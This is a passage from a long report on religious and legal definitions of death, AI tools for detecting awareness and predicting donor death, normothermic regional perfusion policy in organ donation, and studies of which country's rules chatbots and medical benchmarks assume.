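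Neither academy's decisions are binding, and the OIC academy reached its decision by majority vote. But Ghaly (2022) points out in *Islamic ethical perspectives on life-sustaining treatments* that all three organisations agreed that doctors may stop life support after brain death. A minority of scholars disagree because they consider the patient alive and believe that God can reverse any condition.

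A Muslim family that rejects brain death may still have religious support for turning off the ventilator, but an Orthodox Jewish family that also considers a patient alive while the heart beats may not. The Sydney Beth Din regards withdrawing treatment from a living patient as murder if it causes death, so for a family whose rabbi holds that death occurs when the heart stops, whether the ventilator can be turned off depends largely on the definition of death.

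Shia Muslims commonly follow the rulings of a senior jurist, and these jurists also disagree about brain death. Ayatollah Khomeini considered brain death criteria morally acceptable, but other Iranian jurists rejected them, according to *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions*. Ahmad's paper on Sunni law also lists Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani among those who reject brain death. Both papers summarize the rulings second-hand, without their wording or conditions, so a family that follows Sistani should ask his office.

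### Grades of certainty and an 87 per cent score

Ahmad's main question is what weight Islamic law should give to an AI system's estimate that a patient's brain has stopped working. Islamic legal reasoning grades knowledge by how certain it is:

- *Yaqīn* is certainty that leaves no room for doubt.
- *Ẓann ghālib* is strong probability, which is enough for most legal purposes.
- *Shakk* is doubt, which suspends or blocks action.
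- *Wahm* is conjecture, which has no legal effect.

Islamic law also requires *bayyina*, or clear proof, in grave matters, including declarations of death. Classical jurists usually took this to mean the testimony of qualified witnesses. Another principle is that doubt cannot remove a certainty, so a person known to be alive remains alive in law until equally strong evidence shows otherwise. If doubt about whether someone is alive cannot be resolved, precaution requires the more protective conclusion. *The moral code in Islam and organ donation in Western countries* quotes a speaker named Kasule, who applied the principle about certainty to brain death at a seminar in Riyadh in 2012: "life is a certainty and brain death is a doubt".

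Ahmad imagines a system that examines a patient during an evaluation for brain death. It gives an 87 per cent probability that the brain has irreversibly lost its integrative function, and a 13 per cent probability of remaining activity consistent with a minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows inconsistent but real signs of awareness.

In Ahmad's view, this score falls short of certainty and clear proof for three reasons. It is a probability, and converting it to a yes or no with a cut-off would not make it certain. It measures the brain, and brain measurements cannot show whether the soul has left. Developers have trained such systems mostly on European and North American patients, so the systems may be less accurate for patients elsewhere. But the score is more than mere doubt, because other evaluators can reproduce it and researchers have checked such systems against standard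 bedside measures of awareness. Ahmad suggests treating it as *qarīna*, or circumstantial evidence, which can support a conclusion but not establish it alone.

The number could make it harder to declare death. A doctor can use professional judgement when the uncertainty is vague, but has to explain a 13 per cent chance of awareness in the patient's record. Under the principle of precaution, someone would have to justify declaring death despite that chance, and Ahmad finds no existing doctrine for doing so.

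DNA testing raised a similar problem in paternity disputes. Islamic law already established paternity through means such as marriage to the mother, acknowledgement and witnesses. It also let a husband contest paternity through an exchange of oaths, without biological proof. In 2002 the Muslim World League's academy accepted that DNA results were certain or nearly so, but ruled that they should support the traditional methods and not replace them. Some jurists wanted to count DNA as proof in its own right, relying on the medieval scholar Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who defined proof as anything that reveals the truth.

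The comparison is stronger than Ahmad makes it, because the same academy treated brain death similarly in 1987, when it let a medical finding justify stopping the ventilator but not declaring death. The academy might therefore well accept an AI score only as supporting evidence. But DNA is much better evidence than the imagined score, because it directly tests the disputed biological relationship and is nearly always right. The score is an indirect sign of awareness and leaves a 13 per cent doubt.

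Some Muslim scholars would also reject Ahmad's claim that brain measurements cannot show whether the soul has left. Ali explains in *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death* that a scholar named Yasin matched the soul's functions, as Ibn Qayyim described them, to the brain's and concluded that doctors can observe when the soul departs. Yasin could therefore accept a good enough brain measurement as evidence of death, but a jurist who requires the heart to stop would consider even a score of 99.99 per cent irrelevant while the heart was beating.

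### Whether these tools can confirm brain death

Ahmad writes that hospitals or researchers are increasingly evaluating awareness-detection systems as confirmatory tests for brain death, but cites no study that does so. The systems in the paper's survey were built instead to detect awareness in living patients who cannot show it.

This research began in 2006, when a woman in a vegetative state who had shown no awareness at the bedside followed instructions by changing her brain activity in a scanner. Researchers call this cognitive motor dissociation. Ahmad cites 2024 research that found it in up to 14 to 25 per cent of patients in a vegetative state. These patients are legally alive, so the figure is not an estimate of how many brain-dead patients are aware. Rady and Verheijde classify brain death as a disorder of consciousness, but that classification does not make results from vegetative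 patients evidence about brain-dead patients.

Machine learning lets researchers look for awareness without asking the patient to follow instructions. Toker and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 680,000 recordings of electrical activity from human and animal brains. In new patients, its scores correlated with doctors' ratings on standard coma and awareness scales. A European project called PerBrain combines electrical recordings with several kinds of brain scan at three sites. As Ahmad describes them, both projects concern patients with disorders of consciousness. A correlation with bedside ratings does not show how often a system would be wrong about an individual patient, which a family or a jurist would need to know.

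A test for awareness is also poorly suited to confirming death. Although a positive result is strong evidence of awareness, a negative result does not rule it out, as Ahmad acknowledges, and doctors need a negative result they can trust to confirm brain death. The 1986 Israeli protocol addressed this by requiring the first wave to be present, which showed that the equipment and the patient's hearing were working. Without a similar check, an AI system might find no awareness only because the recording was poor.

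The 13 per cent in Ahmad's example would also be hard to interpret because it depends on how common hidden awareness was among the patients used to develop the system. If a quarter of them had it, a score of 13 per cent for a new patient would be evidence against awareness, because it is lower than the starting estimate of 25 per cent. If a full examination had already reduced the chance of awareness to one in 1,000, the same recording would reduce it further, to about one in 2,200. This assumes that the recording is equally strong evidence in both groups, which researchers could establish only by testing the system on patients being evaluated for brain death. Until they do, putting "13 per cent" in the patient's record would give the family and their imam a number that nobody knows how to interpret.

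If hospitals adopt AI brain monitoring, they may start where the rules already require an EEG, such as in Japan. Ahmad reports that Saudi Arabia also requires one, and argues that the caution behind its rule could create demand for AI monitoring that detects activity an EEG misses. Continuous monitoring could raise further problems for Islamic law, which requires a single moment of death to settle inheritance and end a marriage. That moment would be harder to determine if a recording looked flat at 14:00 but showed possible activity at 17:00.

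### Answering "what does my religion say?"

An AI system asked whether Islam accepts brain death can easily find a confident but wrong answer. *A study of the fatawa on brain stem death* searched English-language sources in late 2019 and early 2020. It found that medical literature gave the impression that most Muslim scholars accept brain death, partly because articles kept citing the same references, while Islamic websites generally disapproved of it. A model that relied on medical journals could therefore tell a family that Islam accepts brain death, and one that searched Islamic websites could tell them the opposite.

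Even specialists contradict each other about what some councils decided. Ahmad reports that the Fiqh Council of North America accepted brain death in 2018 with clinical safeguards, but Hussain lists the council among those that rejected it. Hussain also lists the European Council for Fatwa and Research as rejecting brain death, but *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support* reports that this council regards patients whose brains have lost the capacity to perceive as dead or practically dead. A medical AI should check a council's own ruling before telling a family what the council decided.

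Suppose a woman writes: "My father is brain dead. We are Jewish. What does my religion say?" The assistant can safely say that Orthodox rabbis disagree. Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepts brain death if doctors have done the required tests, while other leading rabbis hold that her father is alive until his heart stops. The assistant should ask which rabbi or community her father follows, since his beliefs may differ from hers and may affect how the law applies. It should also suggest that she call his rabbi before the hospital tests him or turns off the ventilator, and ask the doctors how much time she has.

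If she says that he followed Ovadiah Yosef, the assistant can tell her that Yosef accepted brain death but required supervision by experts in Jewish law. A hospital outside Israel may not provide that supervision, so she could ask the rabbi whether the hospital's tests are sufficient.

A Muslim family needs a different answer because their religious authorities may rule separately on whether the patient is dead and whether doctors may stop the ventilator. The assistant can explain that the OIC academy accepts brain death as death and that the Muslim World League's academy does not, but that both allow doctors to stop the ventilator. It should add that some scholars forbid stopping it, and it should ask whose rulings the patient follows. The assistant should address organ donation separately, because permission to stop the ventilator does not establish that the patient is dead.

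The assistant should keep the religious answer separate from the legal one. In most places, a rabbi's or mufti's ruling does not change a patient's legal status, though in Israel or New Jersey it may affect what the hospital must do. If the family asks whether an AI brain scan could settle the matter, the assistant can tell them that researchers developed these tools to detect awareness in living patients, and that a score cannot show whether their religion defines death by the brain, the breath or the heart.

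## Circulatory death and the restarting of blood flow in organ donors

Many people who reject brain death accept that a patient is dead once the heart has stopped for good. Donation after circulatory death relies on this older criterion. Doctors withdraw ventilator support from a living patient, wait for the circulation to stop, and declare death. Surgeons begin work within minutes. In some hospitals they use a pump to restart blood flow inside the body, and one version of the procedure makes the heart beat again. Critics argue that the donor no longer meets the definition of death that the doctors have just applied.

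### From withdrawing support to removing organs

Most of these donors have a severe brain injury but are not brain dead, perhaps because they still have a reflex or take an occasional breath. Others have heart or lung failure, or a disease such as motor neurone disease. Opdam, Pérez-Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing standards for controlled donation after circulatory determination of death in adults*, polled 37 experts from 15 countries on how hospitals should run the process. Together with a companion poll on the definition of death by Procaccio and colleagues, their recommendations give the following sequence:

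1. The treating doctors and the family decide to withdraw support because it can no longer help the patient. Staff should not raise donation before this decision unless the family does. A trained donation specialist who is not treating the patient should then lead the discussion.
2. If the family agrees, staff assess the organs. Where the law allows, they may also give the patient a drug to prevent clots or place wires in blood vessels. These steps help the organs and not the patient.
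3. The treating team stops the ventilator and gives sedatives and pain relief, as it would for any dying patient. Relatives may stay until death.
4. Once a pressure line in an artery shows that the circulation has stopped, nobody intervenes for a set number of minutes. This observation period guards against autoresuscitation, in which the heart restarts by itself.
5. A doctor with no role in the transplant declares death, and the surgeons begin.

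If the patient does not die soon enough, the donation does not go ahead. Organs start to deteriorate as blood pressure falls, and a liver or heart that has gone too long without oxygen may fail in the recipient.

Procaccio and colleagues recommend an observation period of at least five minutes and advise against relying only on a stethoscope or on feeling for a pulse. In a large study that monitored patients continuously after withdrawal of life support, the longest pause before a heart restarted by itself was 4 minutes and 20 seconds, only 40 seconds short of the recommended minimum. Procaccio and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence could change the standard.

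### Waiting times and the countries that allow the practice

In Europe, doctors wait between five and 30 minutes after a donor's heart stops before declaring death, depending on the country. Britain uses five minutes, while Italy has long required 20. Ten minutes after the heart stops, a donor may therefore have been declared dead in London, while doctors in Milan would still be waiting.

The United States had no national minimum waiting period until 2026. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, had required only a "predetermined waiting period" before its board approved a minimum of five minutes (OPTN, 2026). AOPO (2025), which represents the organisations that recover organs, had already told its members not to start recovery or pump blood until five minutes had passed.

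The same changes let families and staff call for a pause if they doubt that withdrawing support is still appropriate. The local procurement organisation must report an unplanned pause within 72 hours of its start or 24 hours of its end, whichever comes first.

These rules now affect about half of American deceased donors. OPTN counted 943 donors after circulatory death in 2010, or 12 per cent of all deceased donors, and 7,283 in 2024, or 43 per cent. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, puts the 2025 figure at about 8,000, or 49.2 per cent, on its page *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*.

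In 2024, 26 countries reported organ donors after circulatory death, according to Opdam and colleagues. These donors made up 28 per cent of the 47,180 deceased donors recorded worldwide that year. The share was 66 per cent in the Netherlands, 51 per cent in Spain, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom, 36 per cent in both Australia and Canada, and 20 per cent or less in France and Italy.

Germany is not among the 20 countries that Opdam and colleagues name. German transplant law has long required doctors to establish brain death before they remove organs. A patient whose heart stops after doctors withdraw life support therefore cannot donate a liver or kidneys in Germany, but could in the Netherlands.

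Even without a ban, planned donation of this kind is hard to introduce where the law on withdrawing life support is restrictive or unclear, as in India, because it requires doctors to withdraw that support from a living patient.

In six of 15 countries that Opdam and colleagues compared, including Spain and France, donation after brain death fell as donation after circulatory death rose. In the other nine, donation after brain death held steady or increased. One concern is that hospitals in the six countries withdraw life support before a severe brain injury has had time to progress to brain death. Another explanation is that doctors now talk to families earlier about a poor outlook, whether or not the patient could donate.

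### How normothermic regional perfusion works

In ordinary organ recovery after circulatory death, surgeons cool the organs and remove them as fast as they can. Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) gives them more time. After the declaration of death, a machine pumps warm, oxygenated blood through the organs while they are still in the body.

In abdominal NRP, surgeons block the aorta, the body's main artery, above the branches that supply the liver and other abdominal organs. The pump then supplies only the organs below the block, and the heart stays still. In thoraco-abdominal NRP, blood also reaches the heart and lungs. The heart starts beating again, and surgeons can test whether it pumps well enough to transplant.

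Miñambres, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) use in controlled donation*, report that teams keep the blood at 35 to 37 °C and usually run the pump for one to two hours. During that time, the liver may regain its normal colour and softness. The main benefit of NRP is that more organs are usable and work better after transplant, though Miñambres and colleagues rate the evidence for better results in recipients as intermediate.

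When surgeons use a pump to restart blood flow in a donor's body, they must keep the blood from reaching the brain. According to Procaccio and colleagues, the brain stops functioning within 30 seconds of the circulation stopping, and it stays that way only if its blood flow does not return. If the pump supplied the brain, some function might come back in a person whom doctors had declared dead.

In thoraco-abdominal NRP, surgeons close the three large arteries that branch off the top of the aorta towards the head and arms, to keep blood from reaching the brain. But a clamp can slip, and some people have unusual arteries or small side vessels that carry blood around the blockage. As a second safeguard, surgeons can cut each artery on the brain's side of the clamp and leave the cut end open (venting). Blood that gets past the clamp then drains out, because there is no pressure to push it up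 into the head.

### Whether the donor is still dead

The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that NRP breaks the dead donor rule because doctors can call the loss of circulation permanent only because nobody is going to reverse it, and NRP then restores it. She told NPR in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that surgeons are taking organs from "people who are no longer dead".

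One reply is that permanence depends on the family and doctors' decision not to resuscitate, and that the team runs the pump to preserve organs, not to reverse that decision. But a loss is permanent only if nobody restores the function. If that function is circulation, the team does restore it, even if only to preserve organs.

The stronger reply is that brain function is what matters. *Expanding controlled donation after the circulatory determination of death* (Domínguez-Gil, Ascher and colleagues, 2021) made permanent loss of blood flow to the brain the standard for declaring circulatory death. Procaccio and colleagues go further and define death as the permanent absence of brain function, whatever the cause. On this view, a stopped heart matters because it cuts off the brain's blood supply. Blood flow in the liver, or even a beating heart, does not bring the donor back to life if no blood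 reaches the brain.

The brain-based standard fits British practice well, because the British code defines every death by the permanent loss of consciousness and breathing, but it fits American law poorly, because the uniform act's circulatory criterion does not mention the brain. Procaccio and colleagues cite a 2022 article whose title states that NRP and American legal standards "are not aligned". Alexandra Glazier and Alexander Capron wrote that article after helping to write the 2021 statement, so two supporters of the brain-based standard agreed with the critics about the wording of American law.

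Supporters of the brain-based reply also have to account for the clamps. If blood flow could restore some brain function, the loss was still reversible when the surgeons started, and their clamps help make it permanent. Supporters can answer that the brain has already stopped functioning and the clamps only keep it in the state it would have stayed in without the pump. Critics can respond that declining to rescue someone is different from blocking a rescue that your own machine would otherwise perform. The two sides disagree about how to describe the surgeons' act, so better measurements of blood flow will not settle the dispute.

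HRSA's explanation does not help the supporters' case, because a brain-based definition requires the brain to have stopped working by the time doctors declare death. HRSA accepts that "brain function may vary from patient to patient" when doctors declare circulatory death, and it promises only that the brain will have stopped working by the time surgeons recover the organs.

The type of NRP may also matter to some donors because of their beliefs about death. Someone who believes a person is alive as long as the heart beats might refuse donation after brain death but accept it after circulatory death. Abdominal NRP leaves the heart still, but thoraco-abdominal NRP restarts it, which such a donor could reasonably see as a different procedure from the one they agreed to.

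### The American policy of November 2026

HRSA began its review after receiving a letter in September 2024 about patient safety, ethics and possible breaches of OPTN policy during NRP. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon on OPTN's patient affairs committee, was the first to tell the agency about cases in which blood flow to the brain appeared to have resumed. Morgan told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life" in such cases. HRSA (2025) ordered OPTN to produce a plan for safety rules, and OPTN set up a working group that October.

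OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a November safety notice, said the network had verified reports of blood reaching the brain. OPTN called them "extremely rare" but gave no number, so outsiders cannot work out how often this happens. It told surgeons to clamp, cut and vent the vessels in both forms of NRP.

On 6 November 2026 OPTN's board approved the initial phase of the first national policy on NRP, which takes effect on 6 December. According to NPR, surgeons should now cut the blood vessels to the brain as well as clamp them. The policy also recommends against drugs that paralyse the donor, because they could hide movement or breathing that would warn the team that blood had reached the brain. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* had used stronger language in May, saying that teams "must not" use such drugs. It also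 said that a donor who showed signs of life should immediately go back to the care of the hospital's own doctors.

The working group found it hard to agree on what counts as a sign of life. According to OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), members debated at the June meeting whether a diaphragm movement would show that blood had reached the brain or could be a spinal reflex. They found that existing research did not fully answer the question, and agreed that the procurement team should stop and call the patient's doctors rather than decide the matter itself.

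Some members doubted that ticking a box on a driving licence application authorises NRP, since few people who do so have thought about the chance of blood reaching the brain. In March the group had agreed that families must be told about NRP whenever a team might use it, in language that an 11- or 12-year-old could read. OPTN's minutes of that meeting list what the explanation should cover, including that the heart may start working again and how surgeons keep blood from the brain. The group chose not to require staff to tell families what would happen if the donor showed signs of life, and left that to hospitals' planning. Members took these positions while drafting the policy, and the board has so far approved only its first phase.

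Morgan told NPR that the policy gives donors little or no extra protection. Critics say that most surgeons already clamp and vent, which is probably true, but Miñambres and colleagues report that American technical guidelines had also accepted clamping alone. The policy therefore changes what some teams may do.

Morgan also objects that the board adopted the first phase as an emergency measure, before the public could comment. In May the network had said that any NRP proposal would go through public comment before reaching the board. An emergency procedure is easier to defend for the venting rule, which addresses an immediate danger, than for the question of whether NRP is acceptable. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, calls the policy "the cart before the horse" because that question remains open.

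Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, replies that NRP is ethical and that "if it is done properly, it is safe". Lynch describes venting as a second safeguard in case a clamp fails. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and about 12 die each day because of the organ shortage, so delay also does harm. But Lynch's points about safety do not address Ross's objection, which would still apply even if no blood reached a donor's brain.

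### How the international consensus differs

Miñambres and colleagues published their consensus in July 2026, four months before the American vote. They polled 31 experts from nine countries and reached agreement on 130 statements, each with at least 75 per cent support. The panel held that nobody should use NRP if it breaks the dead donor rule, and that surgeons must prevent all blood flow to the brain.

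More than 90 per cent of the panel rejected the arguments for prohibiting NRP, including the argument that restoring circulation to the heart breaks the rule. This is weak evidence against those arguments, because 71 per cent of the panel were transplant surgeons, and Miñambres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose people for their experience with NRP and that this probably biased the result.

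The panel's advice on abdominal NRP conflicts with the American advice. Its members agreed that surgeons should clamp the aorta or block it with a balloon, but should not cut and drain it above that point. In its notices, OPTN tells surgeons to do both. A team trained to follow the panel's recommendation would need to change its technique to work in the United States.

When the panel was asked how to make thoraco-abdominal NRP work well, members agreed on clamping or tying off the arteries but not on cutting them. When asked how to keep blood from the brain, they agreed that closing, cutting and draining the arteries together is enough, but did not accept tying them off alone as effective. British and Spanish protocols already include cutting. Two Spanish studies support the combined method. One measured pressure in the arteries at the base of the brain, and the other used a radioactive tracer.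 There is less evidence on whether clamps alone are enough.

Members also agreed that NRP varies between countries partly because their laws differ, and called for global standards on the ethics and law of thoraco-abdominal NRP. This was the panel's judgement, not a survey of statutes. The panel favours giving a clot-preventing drug and placing wires in the blood vessels before death, but only where local law permits it. It also recommends NRP when the observation period exceeds five minutes, because those organs have gone longer without blood. The countries that wait longest to declare death may therefore have the most medical reason to restart the circulation afterwards.

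### Predicting whether a donor will die in time

Surgeons often travel to a donor who then does not die soon enough. Health Tech World's *AI tool could reduce failed organ transplant attempts by 60%* (2025) reports that about half of liver donations after circulatory death do not go ahead for this reason. *Feasibility and Optimization of Donation Advisor*, which describes a Canadian decision tool, adds that unsuccessful attempts cause families undue stress.

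Researchers at Stanford University built a model to predict which donors will die in time to donate a liver. They used data on the brain function, breathing and circulation of more than 2,000 donors from several American transplant centres. The model, which combines many small decision trees, estimates whether a donor will die within 30, 45 or 60 minutes after the breathing tube is removed.

The team tested the model on past donors and then on new ones. HealthDay's *AI model can improve prediction of progression to death* reports areas under the curve of 0.831, 0.812 and 0.805 for the new donors at the three time limits. An area of 0.8 means that if you pick one donor who died within the time limit and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher score four times out of five. The areas were almost the same as in development, which suggests that the model had learned patterns that hold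 beyond its training data.

| | Surgeons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Futile procurements | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Missed opportunities | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy at 30 minutes when surgeons disagreed with each other | 8% | 29% |

Stanford University's *Machine-learning model improves liver transplant decision-making* (2025) reported the fall in futile procurements as a 60 per cent reduction. The model does not find more donors, however, since it missed slightly more opportunities than the surgeons did. When surgeons disagreed, which is when a team most needs help, the model did better than they did but was still usually wrong.

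Another limitation of the Stanford study is that it compared its model with transplant surgeons, not with the intensive care staff who know the patient best. Opdam and colleagues warn that existing scoring systems may be no better than the judgement of an experienced intensive care doctor at the bedside, and their panel advised against relying on any single method. The Stanford study is good evidence that the model could help surgeons decide whether to travel, but it does not show that a hospital should prefer the model to its own intensive care staff.

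Other groups are working on the same problem. *Deep learning unlocks the true potential of organ donation after circulatory death* (Sun, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network, trained at Yale, that can handle measurements taken at irregular intervals, as they usually are in intensive care. UCLA Health's *New AI model can help predict the expiration of donors* describes a model for hearts and lungs. Surgeons can usually use a heart only if the donor dies within about 30 minutes, while the limit for lungs is about two hours.

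These tools should play no part in the decision to withdraw support, which the treating team and family should make before anyone considers donation.

### Using a prediction tool in another country

A prediction made for American donors can be wrong in a country where doctors must wait longer after the heart stops before declaring death. Suppose a liver team accepts a donor only if doctors declare death within 45 minutes of removing the breathing tube, and the donor's heart stops after 35 minutes. With a five-minute wait, doctors declare death at 40 minutes and the donation goes ahead. With Italy's 20-minute wait, they declare death at 55 minutes, after the team has stood down. A model trained on American declarations could correctly predict "death within 45 minutes" in the first hospital and be wrong about the same patient in the second.

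The designers could correct for this if they knew exactly what the model was predicting. With a 20-minute wait, the donor's heart must stop within 25 minutes to meet the 45-minute limit. If it stopped at 25 minutes, an American doctor who waits five minutes would declare death at 30, so an Italian team should use the model's 30-minute prediction instead of its 45-minute one. But this works only if every declaration in the training data followed a five-minute wait. American hospitals set their own waiting periods until 2026, so the data may include several. A model trained to predict when circulation stops would be easier to adapt, because each country could add its own waiting time.

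Differences in how patients die are harder to correct. Opdam and colleagues report large differences in sedation and in how long teams wait before standing down.

| | Sedation after withdrawal of support | Longest wait for death | Attempts in which the patient does not die in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Enough to relieve symptoms | 3 hours | 20% |
| Australia | Enough to relieve symptoms | 90 minutes | 30% |
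| France and Spain | Continuous deep sedation until death | 90 to 180 minutes | Almost none |

A model that has learned how quickly lightly sedated patients die may overestimate how long deeply sedated patients will live, and adding or subtracting minutes will not fix that. NRP also changes the calculation because it can make organs usable when patients take longer to die. A hospital abroad should therefore test the tool on its own past donors, with its own sedation practice, observation period and time limits, before using it to rule out a donor. Spanish and French hospitals would gain little from it, since nearly all of their donors die within the time limit. British and Australian hospitals have more to gain, but a wrong prediction could prevent a donation the family had agreed to.

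## Which country's rules chatbots assume

When a family asks a chatbot about brain death without naming a country, the chatbot may assume a particular country's law. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested which country's legal definition of death chatbots use by default. The closest evidence comes from tests of questions about other areas of law, such as tax and employment, and of medical advice across countries and languages.

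### How the language of a question sets the default

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Patient rights and informed consent rules". The prompts named no country, and each had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. American companies developed four of the models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B), and Chinese companies developed the other three (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

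The models answered every prompt under three conditions, producing 2,520 responses: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each response by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. Mentioning the IRS, the American tax agency, was enough for a response to count as American, even if it didn't name the country. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83 per cent of them.

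The table pools the results for all seven models and gives percentages of responses.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries' rules | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
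| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

With no added instruction, the models applied Chinese rules to about half of the prompts written in Chinese. In English, they applied American rules to about a quarter of the prompts and covered several countries in nearly half. All seven models showed this pattern, whichever country they came from. The American models almost never applied American rules to a prompt written in Chinese.

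The instruction to give only one answer tripled the use of American rules in English, even though it did not include the user's location. Asking for a concise answer in English reduced the share of responses covering several countries from 46 to 28 per cent, and general answers mostly replaced them. A developer who asks for short replies may therefore remove the comparison that would have shown a user that the rules vary.

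The audit did not label clarifying questions separately, so it cannot tell us how often the models asked where the user was.

Newer models did not reliably apply American rules less often than older ones. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 applied them to 25 per cent of English prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash to 54 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, applied them to 49 per cent.

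Wang and Suresh suggest that training data may explain the pattern. Much of the English text on the web comes from the United States, so a phrase like "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies. Feedback from American reviewers during later training could strengthen the pattern. The audit can't distinguish these causes from differences in translation or hidden instructions that companies add to their models.

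The same habit could mislead a Mandarin speaker in New York whose mother is on a ventilator. China required two ancillary tests at the time of the 2018–2019 survey, and an answer based on that rule could convince her that her mother's doctors had skipped compulsory tests.

The audit is good evidence that language affects which country a chatbot assumes, but its percentages are not estimates of how often a chatbot would give a real family the wrong law on death. The prompts were noun phrases, only a few concerned health, and none concerned death. Someone writing about a dying parent would probably use whole sentences and might mention "A&E" or Medicare, which would help indicate the country. A chat app may also have the user's approximate location.

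### The same answer in every language, or an answer that fits the place

A model that gives different medical advice in English and Spanish may have made a mistake, or it may have adapted to a different health system. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) find that researchers disagree about whether models should give the same advice in every language or adapt it to different health systems.

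Some researchers aim for consistency and treat medical knowledge as the same in every language. They usually translate an existing set of questions, keep the original answers, and count any difference between languages as an error. This approach makes sense for questions about how a drug works. It also guards against the danger that people who do not write in English get worse advice.

The other aim is adaptation, where a correct answer can depend on local guidelines, treatments and beliefs. Bui and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT could not reliably recommend colorectal cancer screening that suited the patient's country. Guidelines can differ even when doctors everywhere have access to the same research. For osteoporosis, the American guideline combines a bone density scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking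 countries use a calculator that includes the scan, the patient's age and gender, and about 50 other variables.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between adaptation and consistency. About 81 per cent of anthropologists chose adaptation, while 54 per cent of medical professionals and 61 per cent of researchers who work on language models chose consistency. Among medical professionals, 65 per cent of Germans chose consistency, compared with 43 per cent of Americans. When the team prompted 11 open-weight models to answer as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84 per cent of the time, so a developer could not use them to find out what doctors want.

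The survey made people choose between an answer that ignores the language of the question and one that follows the medical culture of that language. Neither option depends on where the patient is, so the results are of limited use for questions about legal death. A Spanish-speaking family in Newark needs New Jersey's law explained in Spanish, not the law of Spain or Mexico. On questions of legal death, an assistant should base its answer on the law where the patient is, whatever language the question is in.

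Bui and colleagues warn against treating language as a stand-in for culture, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. They also point out that no medical benchmark separates questions that should have one answer everywhere from questions whose answers should vary by place. A single conversation about brain death can contain both kinds. A pupil that reacts to light rules out brain death in Osaka and in Ohio, but whether a patient with no reflexes is legally dead depends on where the patient is.

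### When the test itself assumes a country

A model can also lose marks for following local rules. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, scores each response against criteria doctors wrote for that conversation. Hisada, Endo and colleagues translated the conversations into Japanese and scored the responses against the original English criteria (*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, 2025). GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, down from 0.479 in English. LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model, scored −0.062, mostly because it left out safety information.

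GPT-4.1 lost some marks unfairly. It advised a Japanese patient with diabetes to eat fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader failed the answer on one criterion, partly because it did not mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

Hisada and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess how well the benchmark suited Japan. The model classified 17 per cent of the conversations and 61 per cent of the scoring criteria as needing changes or not applying. No Japanese clinician checked these judgements, so the exact figures are unreliable. The gap is still plausible, because patients in different countries ask similar questions but need different answers. For example, one criterion allowed unsupervised short-term use of a strong steroid that requires a prescription in Japan.

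Doctors have since helped produce a Japanese version of HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) rewrites both the conversations and the criteria. For instance, it replaces American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones, and it replaces an insurer's list of approved clinics with the screening that Japanese towns and employers provide.

Bui and colleagues describe a similar problem in India, where HealthBench penalised a chatbot's advice on breastfeeding for leaving out American federal law. Answers about brain death would be especially vulnerable to this. If an American doctor wrote the grading criteria, a model could lose marks for correctly telling a family in Osaka that their father was still legally alive. Training the model to score higher would then make it worse for Japanese users.

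### Knowing a country's rules and using them

A model may recognise the right country's guideline and still not follow it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,155 recommendations from guidelines in nine countries and regions and from two international bodies. The researchers turned each recommendation into a conversation between a patient and a clinician, and tested eight models in two ways. In the first test, the models read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation in it and name the guideline it came from. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the clinician gave the advice, and the model had to reply.

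The models identified between 71 and 90 per cent of the recommendations but gave the advice themselves in 22 to 63 per cent of conversations. GPT-5 did best and Llama 3 8B worst. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause death or serious harm, GPT-5 gave the right advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

These scores may be too low, since a model that sensibly asked a question before giving advice would probably have failed. The models' poor knowledge of sources is harder to excuse. GPT-5 named the correct guideline for only 30 per cent of recommendations, and no other model reached 14 per cent. A family given the wrong country's rule on brain death might notice the mistake if the answer correctly named the rule's source, but not if it named the wrong source.

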